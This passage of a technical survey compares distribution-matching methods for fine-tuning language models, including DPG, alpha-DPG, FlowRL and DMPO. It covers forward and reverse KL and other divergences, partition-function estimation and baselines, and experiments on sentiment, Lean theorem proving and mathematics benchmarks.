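To find the coefficients λ, the program draws texts from the reference model, weights each by the exponential factor, and adjusts λ until the weighted feature averages match the required averages. In the experiments it stopped once the squared error was below 0.01, which for one feature allows an error of up to 10 percentage points. A requirement that every text must meet would need an infinite coefficient, so in practice the program uses a large finite one.

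Suppose 10% of the reference model's texts mention a woman. The solution for 50% is the tilted target with φ as the reward and β = 0.455 (λ = 1/β ≈ 2.2). A per-text reward can therefore reach 50% once someone has solved for the right coefficient, but it cannot encode the 50% requirement itself, because the right coefficient depends on the reference model. If the reference model mentioned women in 30% of its texts, the same reward and β would give 79%.

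Korbak (2024) calls distribution matching strictly more general than reinforcement learning from human feedback in the doctoral thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences*. This is only narrowly true of the distributions each can target, because any target p that gives every output some probability is the tilted target for the reward β·log(p(y)/a(y)). Distribution matching is more general mainly in that the designer can state the target directly, assign some outputs zero probability, and choose the divergence.

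### Other divergences

Go and colleagues extended DPG from forward KL to every f-divergence. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0, the divergence is D_f(π‖p) = Σ p(y)·f(π(y)/p(y)). Differentiating each term gives f′(π/p)·∇π, and since ∇π = π·∇log π,

∇D_f(π‖p) = E_π[ f′(π(y)/p(y))·∇log π(y) ].

The pseudo-reward is therefore −f′(π/p). The table gives it in terms of w = p/π, with constants removed so that it is zero when the policy and target agree. (The baseline would cancel these constants anyway.)

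| Divergence | f(t) | Pseudo-reward | w = 100 | w = 0.01 | w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −log t | w − 1 | 99 | −0.99 | −1 |
| Reverse KL | t·log t | log w | 4.6 | −4.6 | −∞ |
| Total variation | half the distance from t to 1 | 0.5 if w > 1, −0.5 if w < 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon | t·log(2t/(t+1)) + log(2/(t+1)) | log((1 + w)/2) | 3.9 | −0.68 | −0.69 |

When w is 100, the policy produces an output 100 times less often than it should. Forward KL gives such an output a huge reward, so a single sample can dominate an update. Reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon give moderate rewards. Total variation gives a reward of 0.5, the same as for an output that the policy produces only slightly too rarely.

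When w is 0.01, the policy produces the output 100 times too often, and reverse KL penalizes it most strongly. If the output makes up 10% of the policy's samples, its probability times its pseudo-reward is −0.46 under reverse KL, −0.10 under forward KL, −0.07 under Jensen–Shannon and −0.05 under total variation. Forward KL is therefore best at restoring missing outputs, and reverse KL is best at removing excess ones. Reverse KL cannot target the filtered model because of the minus infinity in the last column.

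Go and colleagues recommend Jensen–Shannon as a reasonable default because its pseudo-reward changes smoothly and is never extreme in either direction. But it lacks forward KL's constant push on lost outputs. If an output has probability 0.1 under the target and 0.001 under the policy, the policy probability times the pseudo-reward is 0.0039, slightly less than under reverse KL. Total variation resists outliers, but near the target, tiny differences flip its pseudo-reward between −0.5 and 0.5, which makes the gradient noisy.

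The choice of divergence can matter less when the policy class contains the target. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) studies a target learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. It proves that, under its assumptions, minimising an estimated reverse KL also makes the forward KL to the target shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons. The theorem applies to the exact minimiser, so the policy could still collapse during training.

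### Between forward and reverse KL

Kruszewski and colleagues take the filtered model as the target and use a family of divergences with one adjustable number, α, between 0 and 1. Their method, α-DPG, has the pseudo-reward

(w^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α).

As α goes to 0, this becomes w − 1, the forward-KL pseudo-reward. As α goes to 1, it becomes log w, the reverse-KL one, for any output with w above zero. For a failed output, w is 0 and the pseudo-reward is −1/(1−α), which grows without limit as α approaches 1. The program therefore drops the factor 1/(1−α), and it also caps the result at 10:

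| α | w = 100, no cap | w = 100, capped | w = 0.01 | Failed output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 10 | −0.99 | −1 |
| 0.25 | 30.6 | 10 | −0.97 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 9 | −0.90 | −1 |
| 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.58 | −0.37 | −1 |
| 0.999 | 0.005 | 0.005 | −0.005 | −1 |

At α = 0.999, the pseudo-reward is nearly the same for every correct output and lower by 1 for every failure. This is ordinary policy gradient with a yes-or-no reward and no KL penalty. When the target is the filtered model, the reverse-KL end of the family therefore does almost nothing to preserve the proportions among correct outputs.

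Kruszewski and colleagues also split the divergence into a part for failures and a part for wrong proportions. If μ is the policy's validity and π_valid is the policy conditioned on passing the check, then

D_α(π, p*) = (1 − μ^α)/(α(1 − α)) + μ^α·D_α(π_valid, p*).

One example compares policies over three outputs, where the first and third are correct and the target gives each of them probability 0.5. An even policy, (0.33, 0.34, 0.33), gives the two correct outputs equal probability, as the target does, but fails 34% of the time. An uneven policy, (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), fails only 10% of the time but gives one correct output eight times the probability of the other. The forward KL is lower for the even policy, at 0.42 against 0.57. At α = 0.5, the uneven policy has the lower divergence, at 0.58 against 0.75. Failures account for 0.21 of that 0.58 and wrong proportions for 0.37. At α = 0.9 the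 gap is much larger, with 1.33 for the uneven policy and 3.47 for the even one. The choice of α therefore sets how much weight validity gets relative to keeping the reference model's proportions.

### Estimating Z

Computing w requires the normalised probability p(y) = P(y)/Z. The reverse-KL update can ignore Z because log Z is a constant that the baseline removes. For forward KL with a single target, an error in Z only changes the step size. With many prompts, each prompt has its own Z, and errors change the balance between prompts. If the reference model passes on half its attempts at one prompt and on 1 in 200 at another, leaving out Z makes the updates for the second prompt 100 times too small relative to those for the first. For the other divergences, an error in Z also changes the relative rewards of different outputs. Under total variation, for example, estimating Z at half its true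 value doubles every w and turns some penalties into rewards.

Z is the average of P(y)/π(y) over the policy's samples, so the program can estimate it from the samples it already has. Z stays the same during training, so Go and colleagues average the estimates from all earlier versions of the policy. This works well for one target with many samples, but less well for thousands of prompts. In Kruszewski and colleagues' experiments, each of about 10,000 theorems came up roughly three times, with four samples each time, and the program estimated Z from the current four.

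Four samples give a very rough estimate. If A1 is 0.1, all four attempts fail 66% of the time. The program then raises the estimate from zero to a minimum of 0.0001, but the prompt contributes nothing to that update because all four samples have the same pseudo-reward. If exactly one attempt passes, the estimate is 0.25 instead of 0.1, and the successful output gets w = 4 instead of 10. But Kruszewski and colleagues found no clear benefit from estimating Z in advance with 128 reference samples per prompt. Four samples were apparently enough for their task, though the comparison does not show how closely either version matched the target.

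DPG also requires the reference model's probability for every sampled output, as does training with a KL penalty. Training without a penalty doesn't require it.

### Noise and baselines

The variance of w over the policy's samples is E_π[w²] − 1, which is the chi-squared divergence of the target from the policy. At the start of training toward the filtered model, this equals 1/A1 − 1, which is 1 when half the reference model's outputs pass and 999 when 1 in 1,000 passes. In the second case, 98% of groups of 16 samples contain no passing output, and each passing output has a weight of 1,000.

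Long outputs make the problem worse because w is a product over tokens. If the log-probabilities of the policy and target differ by an average of 0.01 nats per token on some text, then after 1,000 tokens their probabilities differ by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. Go and colleagues suggest that such noise is why training with forward KL did worse than training with other divergences in several of their experiments, even when they measured the result by forward KL.

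Subtracting a baseline from the weights removes some of the noise. Without one, a failed output has zero weight and no direct effect on the update, while the update pushes up the probability of every other sampled output, including those that are already too common. Even a policy that matched the target exactly would keep moving at random, because every sample would have the same positive weight. Korbak and colleagues show that the natural baseline for the weight P(y)/π(y) is its average, Z. Unlike the average reward in ordinary policy gradient, Z does not change as the policy changes, so the program can keep improving its estimate of Z throughout training. With Z subtracted, failed outputs have negative weights and a policy that matches the target stays where it is.

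For other divergences, the average pseudo-reward depends on the policy. Go and colleagues use a moving average as the baseline, and Kruszewski and colleagues compare each sample's pseudo-reward with the average for the other samples from the same prompt.

### Samples from an older policy

Parshakova and colleagues first tried DPG with fresh samples from the current policy and had trouble making it converge. They suspected this was partly because the sampling distribution kept changing, so they sampled from a separate, fixed policy q and replaced the weight P(y)/π(y) with P(y)/q(y). The gradient is still correct on average as long as q can produce everything the target can. They updated q to the current policy only when that policy did better on held-out data.

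Khalifa and colleagues replaced q when the current policy had a lower forward KL to the target. The difference between the two divergences is

KL(p‖q) − KL(p‖π) = (1/Z)·E_q[ (P(y)/q(y))·log(π(y)/q(y)) ],

so the program can decide which is closer from samples of q alone, and an error in Z does not change the decision. The estimate is still noisy when a few samples have most of the weight. With an older q, the baseline must be Z·π(y)/q(y), as Korbak and colleagues prove, because a constant would no longer average out of the gradient.

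Keeping q requires a second copy of the model in memory. Kruszewski and colleagues avoided this by sampling from the current policy, and they capped the pseudo-reward to control the noise.

### Fine-tuning on filtered samples

The simplest forward-KL method never updates q at all. Let q be the reference model and the target the filtered model. Then p*(y)/a(y) is 1/A1 for every output that passes and zero for every output that fails, so

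−∇KL(p*‖π) = (1/A1)·E_a[ v(y)·∇log π(y) ],

where v(y) is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. To follow this gradient, a developer samples from the reference model, discards the failures, and trains the policy on the rest in the same way as on any other text. Many developers already do this under the name of rejection sampling fine-tuning, and Kruszewski and colleagues point out that it is a forward-KL method.

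It avoids most of the difficulties above. The density-ratio cap keeps every weight at or below 1/A1, and all correct samples for the same prompt have equal weights. Z matters only for the balance between prompts. If the developer pools all passing samples, a prompt with 90% validity supplies nine times as many examples as one with 10%, so training favours prompts that were already easy. Keeping the same number of passing samples per prompt corrects this.

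The main drawback is wasted sampling. The reference model never improves, so a prompt with A1 = 0.001 needs 1,000 attempts per useful example throughout training. DPG can instead sample from the current policy, which produces valid outputs more often as it trains. If the set of examples is fixed, the policy can also memorise them instead of learning the distribution they came from.

Filtering the current policy's outputs to save samples changes the objective. The update becomes E_π[v(y)·∇log π(y)], the gradient of average reward with no KL penalty. Keeping the filtered model as the target would require weighting each sample by a(y)/π(y), which would give DPG again.

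### What clipping changes

Capping the pseudo-reward reduces noise by limiting the influence of any one sample, but it also biases the gradient. With a cap of 10 at α = 0, every output with w above 11 gets the same pseudo-reward, whether the target makes it 20 or 20,000 times more likely than the policy does.

This weakens the main advantage of forward KL. For an output with a target probability of 0.1 and a policy probability of 0.001, probability times pseudo-reward falls from 0.099 to 0.01. If the policy probability is one in a million, it falls from 0.1 to 0.00001, about the same as under reverse KL, so an output that the policy has almost stopped producing is nearly as hard to recover.

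If the policy can represent the target, though, the cap does not change where training ends. The cap has no effect at the target, where every w is 1, and no policy can have every output above the cap, because w averages 1 over the policy's samples. If the policy class does not include the target, the cap can change which policy training ends at, favouring policies that leave out rare outputs.

Estimating Z from a small group also limits w, even without a cap. If the same N samples supply both the weights and the estimate of Z, their values of w average exactly 1, so none can exceed N. With four samples per prompt, w should never exceed 4, well below the level at which the cap used by Kruszewski and colleagues takes effect. Yet they report that α-DPG is unstable without a cap when α is 0.5 or less. The cap should matter only if Z comes from other samples or if the policy that produced the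 samples differs from the one in training.

### FlowRL

Generative flow networks are models trained to build objects step by step so that each finished object appears with a probability proportional to its reward. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, adapt one of their training losses to language models. In its basic form, the loss for a sampled output is

[ log Z_φ + log π(y) − log a(y) − r(y)/β ]²,

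where Z_φ is the output of a small network that reads the prompt. If Z_φ equals the true Z, the bracket is log(π(y)/p_β(y)), so the loss is zero for all outputs only when the policy matches the tilted target.

Zhu and colleagues describe this as a shift from maximising reward to matching a distribution that preserves diversity. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) object that FlowRL still minimises reverse KL and so can still concentrate on a few modes. The FlowRL paper confirms that the method minimises reverse KL. Its abstract gives reverse KL as the objective, and a footnote explains that reverse KL was chosen because only the policy can be sampled. An appendix proves that, on the policy's own samples, the loss has the same gradient as the reverse KL up to a factor of 2. The basic method therefore has the same objective, J, as reward maximisation with a KL penalty.

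The learned partition function does not change this. If the same loss trains Z_φ, the best value of log Z_φ is the average of r/β − log(π/a), which is J/β. This is the usual policy-gradient baseline, and it equals log Z only when the policy matches the target. FlowRL does not need an accurate Z because it uses reverse KL. The footnote's reason for choosing reverse KL is also weaker than it looks, since DPG fits forward KL with samples from the policy, and the main obstacle to doing so is noise in the weights.

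The loss that FlowRL uses in practice differs from the basic form in ways that change the target. The basic loss caused unstable training on outputs of up to 8,000 tokens, so Zhu and colleagues divide log π(y) and log a(y) by the output's length, |y|. They also replace the reward with r̂, the reward minus its group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Setting the new loss to zero gives

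π(y) = a(y)·exp( |y|·(r̂(y)/β − log Z_φ) ).

The tilt now depends on length. If the inner bracket is 0.005 for two correct answers, a 1,000-token answer becomes about 148 times as likely as under the reference model, and a 2,000-token answer becomes about 22,000 times as likely. Correct answers therefore keep their original odds relative to each other only if they have the same length. As in GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation also makes the strength of the tilt depend on the policy's current validity.

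At 50% validity, r̂ is 2 higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The paper's setting corresponds to β = 1/15, so the loss is zero only if log(π/a) per token is 30 nats higher for right answers. No realistic policy has a gap close to that large, so the reference model has little influence on the result.

FlowRL also reuses samples from a slightly older policy and weights each by π(y)/π_old(y), clipped to a range around 1. Without these weights, average math accuracy was about nine percentage points lower. The clipping adds another bias, similar to the one in PPO.

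### Matching within a group

Li and colleagues try to approximate forward KL by matching probabilities only within each group of outputs sampled for a prompt. Their method, Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO), gives each output in the group a target share proportional to exp(r/α), where α is a temperature unrelated to the α in α-DPG. The policy's share for each output is proportional to the exponential of its average log-probability per token. DMPO adds the average squared difference between the target and policy shares to the usual GRPO loss.

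Both sets of shares sum to one within the group, so DMPO does not need Z. Li and colleagues use squared differences because the gradient of forward KL contains the ratio of the target share to the policy's share, which can become extremely large. The squared loss keeps updates bounded, but it responds more weakly to outputs whose policy share is far below their target share.

The group target also differs from the tilted target in that it leaves out the reference model. It gives two correct answers in a group equal shares even if the reference model gives one of them a much higher probability. In this respect DMPO resembles MARA, the reward change that GX-Chen and colleagues proposed, although the GRPO part of the loss can still include a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

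Li and colleagues state that if the matching term dominates and its loss reaches zero, the policy samples outputs in proportion to exp(r/α). This does not follow when the shares are computed from average log-probabilities per token. Two correct answers that both average −0.5 have equal shares, but if one has 100 tokens and the other 200, the policy produces the shorter one e^50 times as often. If a right and a wrong answer have 100 tokens each, their rewards differ by 1, and α = 1, zero loss requires the odds of the right answer over the wrong one to be e^100, while the target odds are e.

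DMPO is only loosely a forward-KL method. Forward KL to the full target gives a rarely sampled output a large weight to make up for its rarity, and DMPO has no such weight. It can equalise the probabilities of correct answers that appear together in a group, but a correct answer that the policy has stopped producing appears in no group, so it doesn't affect the matching loss.

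## What happens when different objectives are compared in experiments?

Forward KL gives a strong training signal on outputs that the policy has almost stopped producing, but its weights are noisy, and we can't tell from theory alone which effect matters more in a real training run. A controlled experiment would give every method the same target, starting model and computing budget, change only the divergence, and measure how far each final policy is from the target. Go and colleagues came close to this in 2023, with models that are tiny by today's standards. Later experiments use larger models and harder tasks, but they usually change the target along with the divergence, or compare against a baseline that has no tilted target.

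### Four divergences on small models

Go and colleagues compared forward KL, reverse KL, total variation and Jensen–Shannon on thirteen tasks. Most runs used a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 model to generate texts of up to 40 tokens. They estimated each policy's distance from the target under all four divergences, wherever these were finite.

In the sentiment task, the reward was log φ(y), where φ(y) is a classifier's probability that the text is positive, and β was 0.1. The tilted target is therefore proportional to a(y)·φ(y)^10, which is sharp: a text with φ = 0.5 gets about a thousandth of the weight of an equally likely text with φ = 1. The reverse-KL policy had by far the lowest reverse KL and the highest sentiment score, but it did badly on the other three divergences and had low entropy. Its texts also shared more phrases with each other, with an overlap score of 0.70, compared with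 0.62 to 0.65 for the other policies. The other policies moved closer to the target on all four divergences during training, and Jensen–Shannon did best overall.

The Jensen–Shannon policy kept more of the target's variety than the reverse-KL policy, but it also produced texts that the target makes extremely unlikely. In the samples that Go and colleagues print, all six texts from the reverse-KL policy have a sentiment score φ of 1.00, while three of the six from the Jensen–Shannon policy score 0.06 or less. The target gives a text with φ = 0.06 less than a trillionth of the weight of a text with φ = 1 that is equally likely under the base model. Six texts are too few to estimate a failure rate, but texts that score this low should practically never appear in a sample from the target.

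Forward KL did worst on the word constraints, which required every text to contain a given word ("amazing", "restaurant", "amusing" or "Wikileaks"). It lost to the other objectives even when scored by forward KL. On average, 45% of its texts contained the required word, compared with 60% for both reverse KL and total variation and 66% for Jensen–Shannon. Go and colleagues suspect that noise was the cause. Larger batches reduced the noise, but forward KL still did comparatively badly. It did so despite having an advantage, because they had tuned the training settings on forward KL and reused them for the other objectives.

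In the word experiments, policies trained with other objectives scored better on forward KL than the policies trained to minimize it. All of these policies belong to the same class, so the forward-KL runs must have stopped before reaching the minimum, unless the estimates are wrong. That is possible, because importance sampling can miss parts of the target that a narrow policy never produces. The word experiments therefore mainly compare how easily each objective trains, and give little evidence about which policy each would reach with unlimited training. In most of the other tasks too, one or two objectives were ahead on every divergence. Reverse KL gave the best results on a task where all biographies had to mention science and half had to favour female pronouns, though apparently with less diversity. Total variation did poorly on a task where the policy started close to the target.

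Go and colleagues also ran a test in which the policy class contained the target. They trained a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on film reviews back toward the original GPT-2, which has the same architecture. The reverse-KL policy lost much of its entropy early on, then recovered and converged to the target. Forward KL again progressed slowly, and it moved away from the target as measured by total variation. The reverse-KL recovery supports GX-Chen and colleagues' reply that reverse KL need not collapse a flexible policy. The test was easy, though, because the original GPT-2 is an ordinary language model that rules out very little, whereas a verifier with a small β rules out every failure. In Dymetman's three-token experiment, training at small β collapsed even when the target was reachable.

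The differences between objectives persisted as the models grew. On the sentiment task, Go and colleagues tested models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The average score rose steadily with size, and the general order of the four objectives stayed the same. They expected the pattern to hold for still larger models, but they were extrapolating from one task.

### A theorem prover with 7 billion parameters

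Kruszewski and colleagues tested α-DPG on DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model that writes Lean proofs. They trained on about 10,000 solvable problems and held out 200 for testing. Every method was trained for 200 updates with 512 proofs per update and a limit of 1,024 tokens per proof. They then sampled 256 proofs per test problem. Pass@256 is therefore the share of test problems with at least one valid proof, and each problem accounts for half a percentage point.

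The baselines were all policy-gradient methods. GRPO was used in its Dr. GRPO form, and RLOO, GPG and ReMax are simpler related methods. To preserve diversity, one baseline uses a strong KL penalty, another gives a bonus for unlikely correct proofs, and a third trains directly on pass@k. The last column of the table gives the entropy, in nats, of the premises (the earlier theorems that a proof cites).

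| Method | β | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Premise entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | – | 55.3% | 86.5% | 4.14 |
| GRPO | 0 | 70.0% | 81.0% | 2.60 |
| RLOO | 0 | 70.5% | 81.5% | 2.45 |
| GPG | 0 | 71.8% | 81.0% | 2.54 |
| ReMax | 0 | 69.5% | 84.5% | 2.92 |
| GRPO, strong penalty | 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 3.94 |
| GRPO, bonus for unlikely proofs | 0.001 | 67.7% | 86.0% | 3.23 |
| Pass@k training | 0.001 | 55.9% | 87.5% | 4.27 |
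| α-DPG, α = 0 (forward KL) | – | 61.8% | 88.0% | 3.90 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | – | 62.0% | 88.5% | 3.87 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.5 | – | 62.8% | 86.5% | 3.86 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.75 | – | 64.8% | 86.5% | 3.68 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | – | 67.0% | 86.0% | 3.47 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.96 | – | 69.6% | 86.0% | 3.16 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.97 | – | 70.3% | 81.5% | 2.85 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.995 | – | 72.0% | 82.5% | 2.59 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | – | 71.7% | 81.5% | 2.54 |

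Training at α = 0.25 gave the best coverage, solving 177 of the 200 problems, compared with 173 for the reference model and 162 for GRPO. Near α = 1 the method matched ordinary reinforcement learning, as expected from the algebra. GRPO was well ahead of the reference model with few attempts per problem, but had fallen behind it by about the 16th attempt. The policy trained at α = 0.25 was ahead of the reference model at every number of attempts. It was behind GRPO with the bonus for unlikely proofs at first, but ahead from four attempts on.

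GRPO and α-DPG at α = 0.999 made most medium-difficulty problems easy, but left many hard ones with no valid proof in 256 attempts. Overall, GRPO solved 11 fewer problems than the reference model. At α = 0.25, Kruszewski and colleagues count only three problems that became unsolvable. The total solved rose by four, so seven others must have become solvable. Seven gains against three losses could easily be luck (a sign test gives p = 0.34), so the evidence that α-DPG improves on the reference model's coverage is weak. The evidence that α-DPG at α = 0.25 covers more problems than GRPO is much stronger, because the gap is 15 problems.

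Results may also vary a lot between training runs. When α rose from 0.96 to 0.97, the model solved nine fewer problems, a larger drop than between 0.25 and 0.96. At 0.98, it solved four more than at 0.97. No theory predicts such a sharp drop at 0.97. Kruszewski and colleagues computed their error bars by resampling, which does not measure how much the results would vary if training were repeated.

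Another way to read the results is to compare methods that reached about the same pass@1:

| Pass@1 | α-DPG, pass@256 | Policy gradient, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 61% to 62% | 88.5% (α = 0.25) | 87.0% (GRPO, β = 0.1) |
| 67% to 68% | 86.0% (α = 0.9) | 86.0% (GRPO, bonus for unlikely proofs) |
| About 69.5% | 86.0% (α = 0.96) | 84.5% (ReMax) |
| About 70% | 81.5% (α = 0.97) | 81.0% (GRPO) |
| About 72% | 82.5% (α = 0.995) | 81.0% (GPG) |

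α-DPG is never behind, but its lead is at most three problems, and it had thirteen settings of α from which to find a good match while each baseline had one. Most of the difference between α = 0.25 and GRPO therefore looks like movement along a trade-off that all these methods share. What α-DPG clearly offers is one dial that reaches every part of that trade-off.

The comparison is a weaker test of reverse KL, because the four baselines that lost coverage all had β = 0 and so had no tilted target. Only GRPO with β = 0.1 combined a substantial penalty with the ordinary update. Its tilted target multiplies the odds of a valid proof by e^10, about 22,000, so it is nearly the filtered model, which is also α-DPG's target. If the reverse-KL objective itself caused the loss of coverage, coverage should have fallen in this run too, but it did not. This run may not have minimised the reverse KL exactly,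 however, because the gradient of GRPO's usual KL estimate is faulty.

The best policy, trained with α = 0.997, reached a pass@1 of 72.2% on the test problems, well below the filtered model's, which would be at least 86.5%. The runs lasted about three passes through the data, and a method that changes the policy more slowly will look better at preserving diversity after a fixed number of steps. This problem is clearest for pass@k training, which used half the learning rate of most other methods and 16 problems per update instead of 128, so its pass@1 may have stayed the same because the policy was trained so little.

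Kruszewski and colleagues did not report how far each policy was from the filtered model. Their diversity measures correlate with pass@256 but include all 256 attempts at a problem, even the failures. The reference model's premise entropy corresponds to an even choice among about 63 premises, and GRPO's to an even choice among about 13. A developer would want some of that drop, because the filtered model would also discard the failed proofs. On one problem, GRPO produced the same proof 16 times out of 16.

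A useful follow-up would be to raise α gradually during training. If the final policy kept more diversity than one trained at high α throughout, the path of training would be responsible for at least part of the diversity loss. If it kept no more, the more likely cause would be that the best policy the network can represent is itself less diverse.

### FlowRL and matching within a group

Zhu and colleagues report larger gains for FlowRL, averaging 10.0% over GRPO and 5.1% over PPO on six mathematics benchmarks. For mathematics, they trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. FlowRL also did better than both methods in programming, for which they trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They describe FlowRL's solutions as substantially more diverse.

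These results cannot show that one divergence is better than another, because FlowRL itself minimises a reverse KL and its practical loss has a different target from GRPO's. The main measure is average accuracy over 16 attempts, which rises when a policy is right more often but does not depend on whether its correct answers vary.

Li and colleagues later ran FlowRL as a baseline for their own method, DMPO, and found no such gain in mathematics. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, FlowRL averaged 40.2% against GRPO's 42.5% and scored lower on all six test sets. The base model and training data were different, so this was not an exact replication, but it suggests that FlowRL's advantage depends on the setting.

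DMPO, published in May 2026, extends GRPO with distribution matching within each group of sampled answers. Li and colleagues tested it mainly on hard optimisation problems, such as finding a short tour through many cities, where many answers are valid but few are nearly optimal. The quality ratio compares an answer's value with that of a standard solver's answer, and an invalid answer scores zero.

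| Test | GRPO | FlowRL | DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation from images, quality ratio | 38.4% | 38.9% | 43.1% |
| Optimisation from text, quality ratio | 40.1% | – | 43.9% |
| Mathematics, average accuracy | 42.5% | 40.2% | 44.5% |
| Visual reasoning after training on optimisation only, average accuracy | 36.8% | – | 37.1% |

The gain on optimisation is fairly large, but matching alone does not produce it. When Li and colleagues removed the GRPO part of the loss, the quality ratio on the image tasks was 38.5%, level with GRPO. A version with Jensen–Shannon in place of squared error scored 38.6%. They conclude that the two parts of the loss complement each other. The result also depends on the temperature of the group target. With the matching weight fixed, scores on the image tasks ranged from 38.2% to 43.2% across four temperatures, and the lowest score was no better than GRPO's.

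It is harder to tell whether DMPO preserves diversity. With 16 attempts per problem, its quality ratio reached 58.3% while GRPO's levelled off at 51.9%, which is consistent with a policy that still explores. But DMPO had lower entropy than GRPO during training. Li and colleagues call this structured diversity, meaning varied strategies without random choices of token. A simpler possible explanation for DMPO's better results is that it kept reasoning at length. Its answers stayed near 400 tokens, while GRPO's shrank from about 600 to under 200. The experiment doesn't test how well either method keeps the reference model's proportions, because all the methods used β = 0 and DMPO's group target leaves out the reference model.

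### Changing the penalty toward the reference model

Other studies keep ordinary reward training and change the KL penalty. *The Choice of Divergence* trained Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and on writing database queries. Its forward-KL and Jensen–Shannon versions beat GRPO on both pass@1 and pass@k. Models trained with a reverse-KL penalty, or with no penalty, could still answer only about 85% of the problems they had solved before training. In one example, the reverse-KL policy used a single style of solution, while the forward-KL policy used several.

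Besides using a different divergence from ordinary GRPO, the method first sorts the training problems by how often the reference model succeeds. It trains on hard problems using the reward with no penalty, and on nearly solved problems using only the divergence term. That term uses one stored answer per problem from the reference model, and a problem stays in this group only if its stored answer is correct. Each stored answer is therefore a sample from the filtered model, and the forward-KL version amounts to fine-tuning on filtered samples for the easy problems and GRPO on the hard ones.

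Training on one stored answer per problem cannot directly teach a policy to keep several answers to that problem, so the benefit may come mostly from rehearsing old skills and less from forward KL's tendency to cover a whole distribution. The natural control would be a reverse-KL penalty applied only to the same easy problems. Without it, a comparison with standard GRPO measures only the combined effect of all the changes.

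*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* reaches the opposite conclusion about the direction of the penalty, based on experiments that train Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics. With the less noisy KL estimate that GRPO normally uses, the reverse-KL penalty gave a higher pass@16 than the forward-KL penalty on five of six test sets, including MATH500 (84.8% against 75.6%). Forward KL scored higher on the 2025 AIME (18.9% against 11.8%). Reverse KL's average lead was about 4.6 points, and it shrank to 1.5 when both versions subtracted a rough baseline from the penalty. The paper suggests that forward KL keeps entropy higher than is useful for mathematics.

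These results are evidence about which penalty to use at the tested settings. They do not show that reverse KL fits a given target better, because reversing the penalty changes the target. At small β, the new target's extra failures would lower accuracy somewhat even with perfect training. The experiments did not include a distribution-matching method, which could have kept the target fixed.

The same paper also has results on a larger scale, with up to 30 billion parameters. Its method, FRPO, corrects the penalty's gradient so that each token also answers for the KL that later tokens incur. Averaged over the six test sets, pass@16 was:

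| Base model | Before training | GRPO, no penalty | GRPO, usual penalty | FRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.2% | 49.5% | 50.9% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.5% | 59.1% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 55.6% | 64.6% | 61.8% | 72.6% |

Every form of training in the table beat the reference model at 16 attempts, including GRPO with no penalty, whereas in the Lean experiment GRPO had already lost its lead at 16. The number of attempts the reference model needs to catch up therefore varies a great deal between tasks and models, and here it may be more than 16. In the largest model, a reverse-KL penalty with a corrected gradient raised pass@16 by 8 points over no penalty and kept entropy higher than the usual penalty did. The 4-billion-parameter model did slightly better with the usual penalty, so the correction does not reliably help.

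A seemingly small implementation change mattered more than the direction of the KL. When the researchers subtracted the KL penalty from the reward before GRPO's normalisation, training collapsed at all three sizes. It is therefore risky to blame a poor result on reverse KL without checking how it was implemented.

### Sampling settings

Kruszewski and colleagues sampled all their policies at temperature 1 with a top-p of 0.99. At each position, top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches p and discards the rest, so a rare token can become impossible to sample. Suppose a policy gives one opening token a probability of 99.5% and leaves 0.5% for an alternative that leads to the only valid proof. Over 256 attempts, the policy would sample the alternative at least once with probability 72%. With a top-p of 0.99 it would never sample it, because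 the first token alone exceeds the threshold. Some of the problems that became "unsolvable" after GRPO may therefore still have had valid proofs in the policy's untruncated distribution. Top-p sampling affects sharp policies most, so it could exaggerate the gap between α = 0.25 and the penalty-free methods.

Zhu and colleagues evaluated at temperature 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95. At that temperature, probabilities of 90% and 10% for two tokens become about 97.5% and 2.5%, and the top-p rule then discards the less likely token. Average accuracy under these settings therefore gives almost no information about the less common answers that a policy has kept.

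Changing the sampling temperature might also reproduce part of the trade-off between precision and coverage without any training. Sampling the reference model at a lower temperature makes it favour its more likely proofs, which can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256, much as GRPO did. Raising a trained policy's temperature has the opposite effect, though Yue and colleagues found that it did not close the gap in pass@k. For the Lean prover, a direct test would be to evaluate the reference model, GRPO and α-DPG over a range of temperatures with no top-p limit, and compare their coverage at equal pass@1.

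## Which objective better keeps the target's limits on optimisation?

Neither direction of KL ensures that a policy near the target keeps all of the target's limits. A policy with a small reverse KL to the target rarely produces what the target avoids, but it may omit much of what the target produces. A policy with a small forward KL still produces nearly everything the target does, but a small share of its samples can be anything. Neither divergence enforces the density-ratio cap. Accuracy and pass@k do not show which limits a trained policy has kept, so it helps to work out what each divergence rules out when the policy is close to the target but not equal to it.

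### What a small reverse KL guarantees

Take any set of outputs E, and let π(E) and p(E) be its probabilities under the policy and the target. Sorting outputs into just two groups, E and everything else, can only lower a KL divergence, so

KL(π‖p) ≥ π(E)·log[π(E)/p(E)] + (1 − π(E))·log[(1 − π(E))/(1 − p(E))].

The parts of the right-hand side that involve only π(E) add up to at least −log 2, and the part with 1 − p(E) is never negative. If the reverse KL is ε, it follows that

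π(E) ≤ (ε + log 2) / log(1/p(E)).

This limit on leakage becomes tighter as E becomes rarer under the target. Suppose the reference model passes a check half the time and β is 0.001. The tilted target then fails with probability about e^(−1,000), so a policy 5 nats away from it can fail at most 0.6% of the time.

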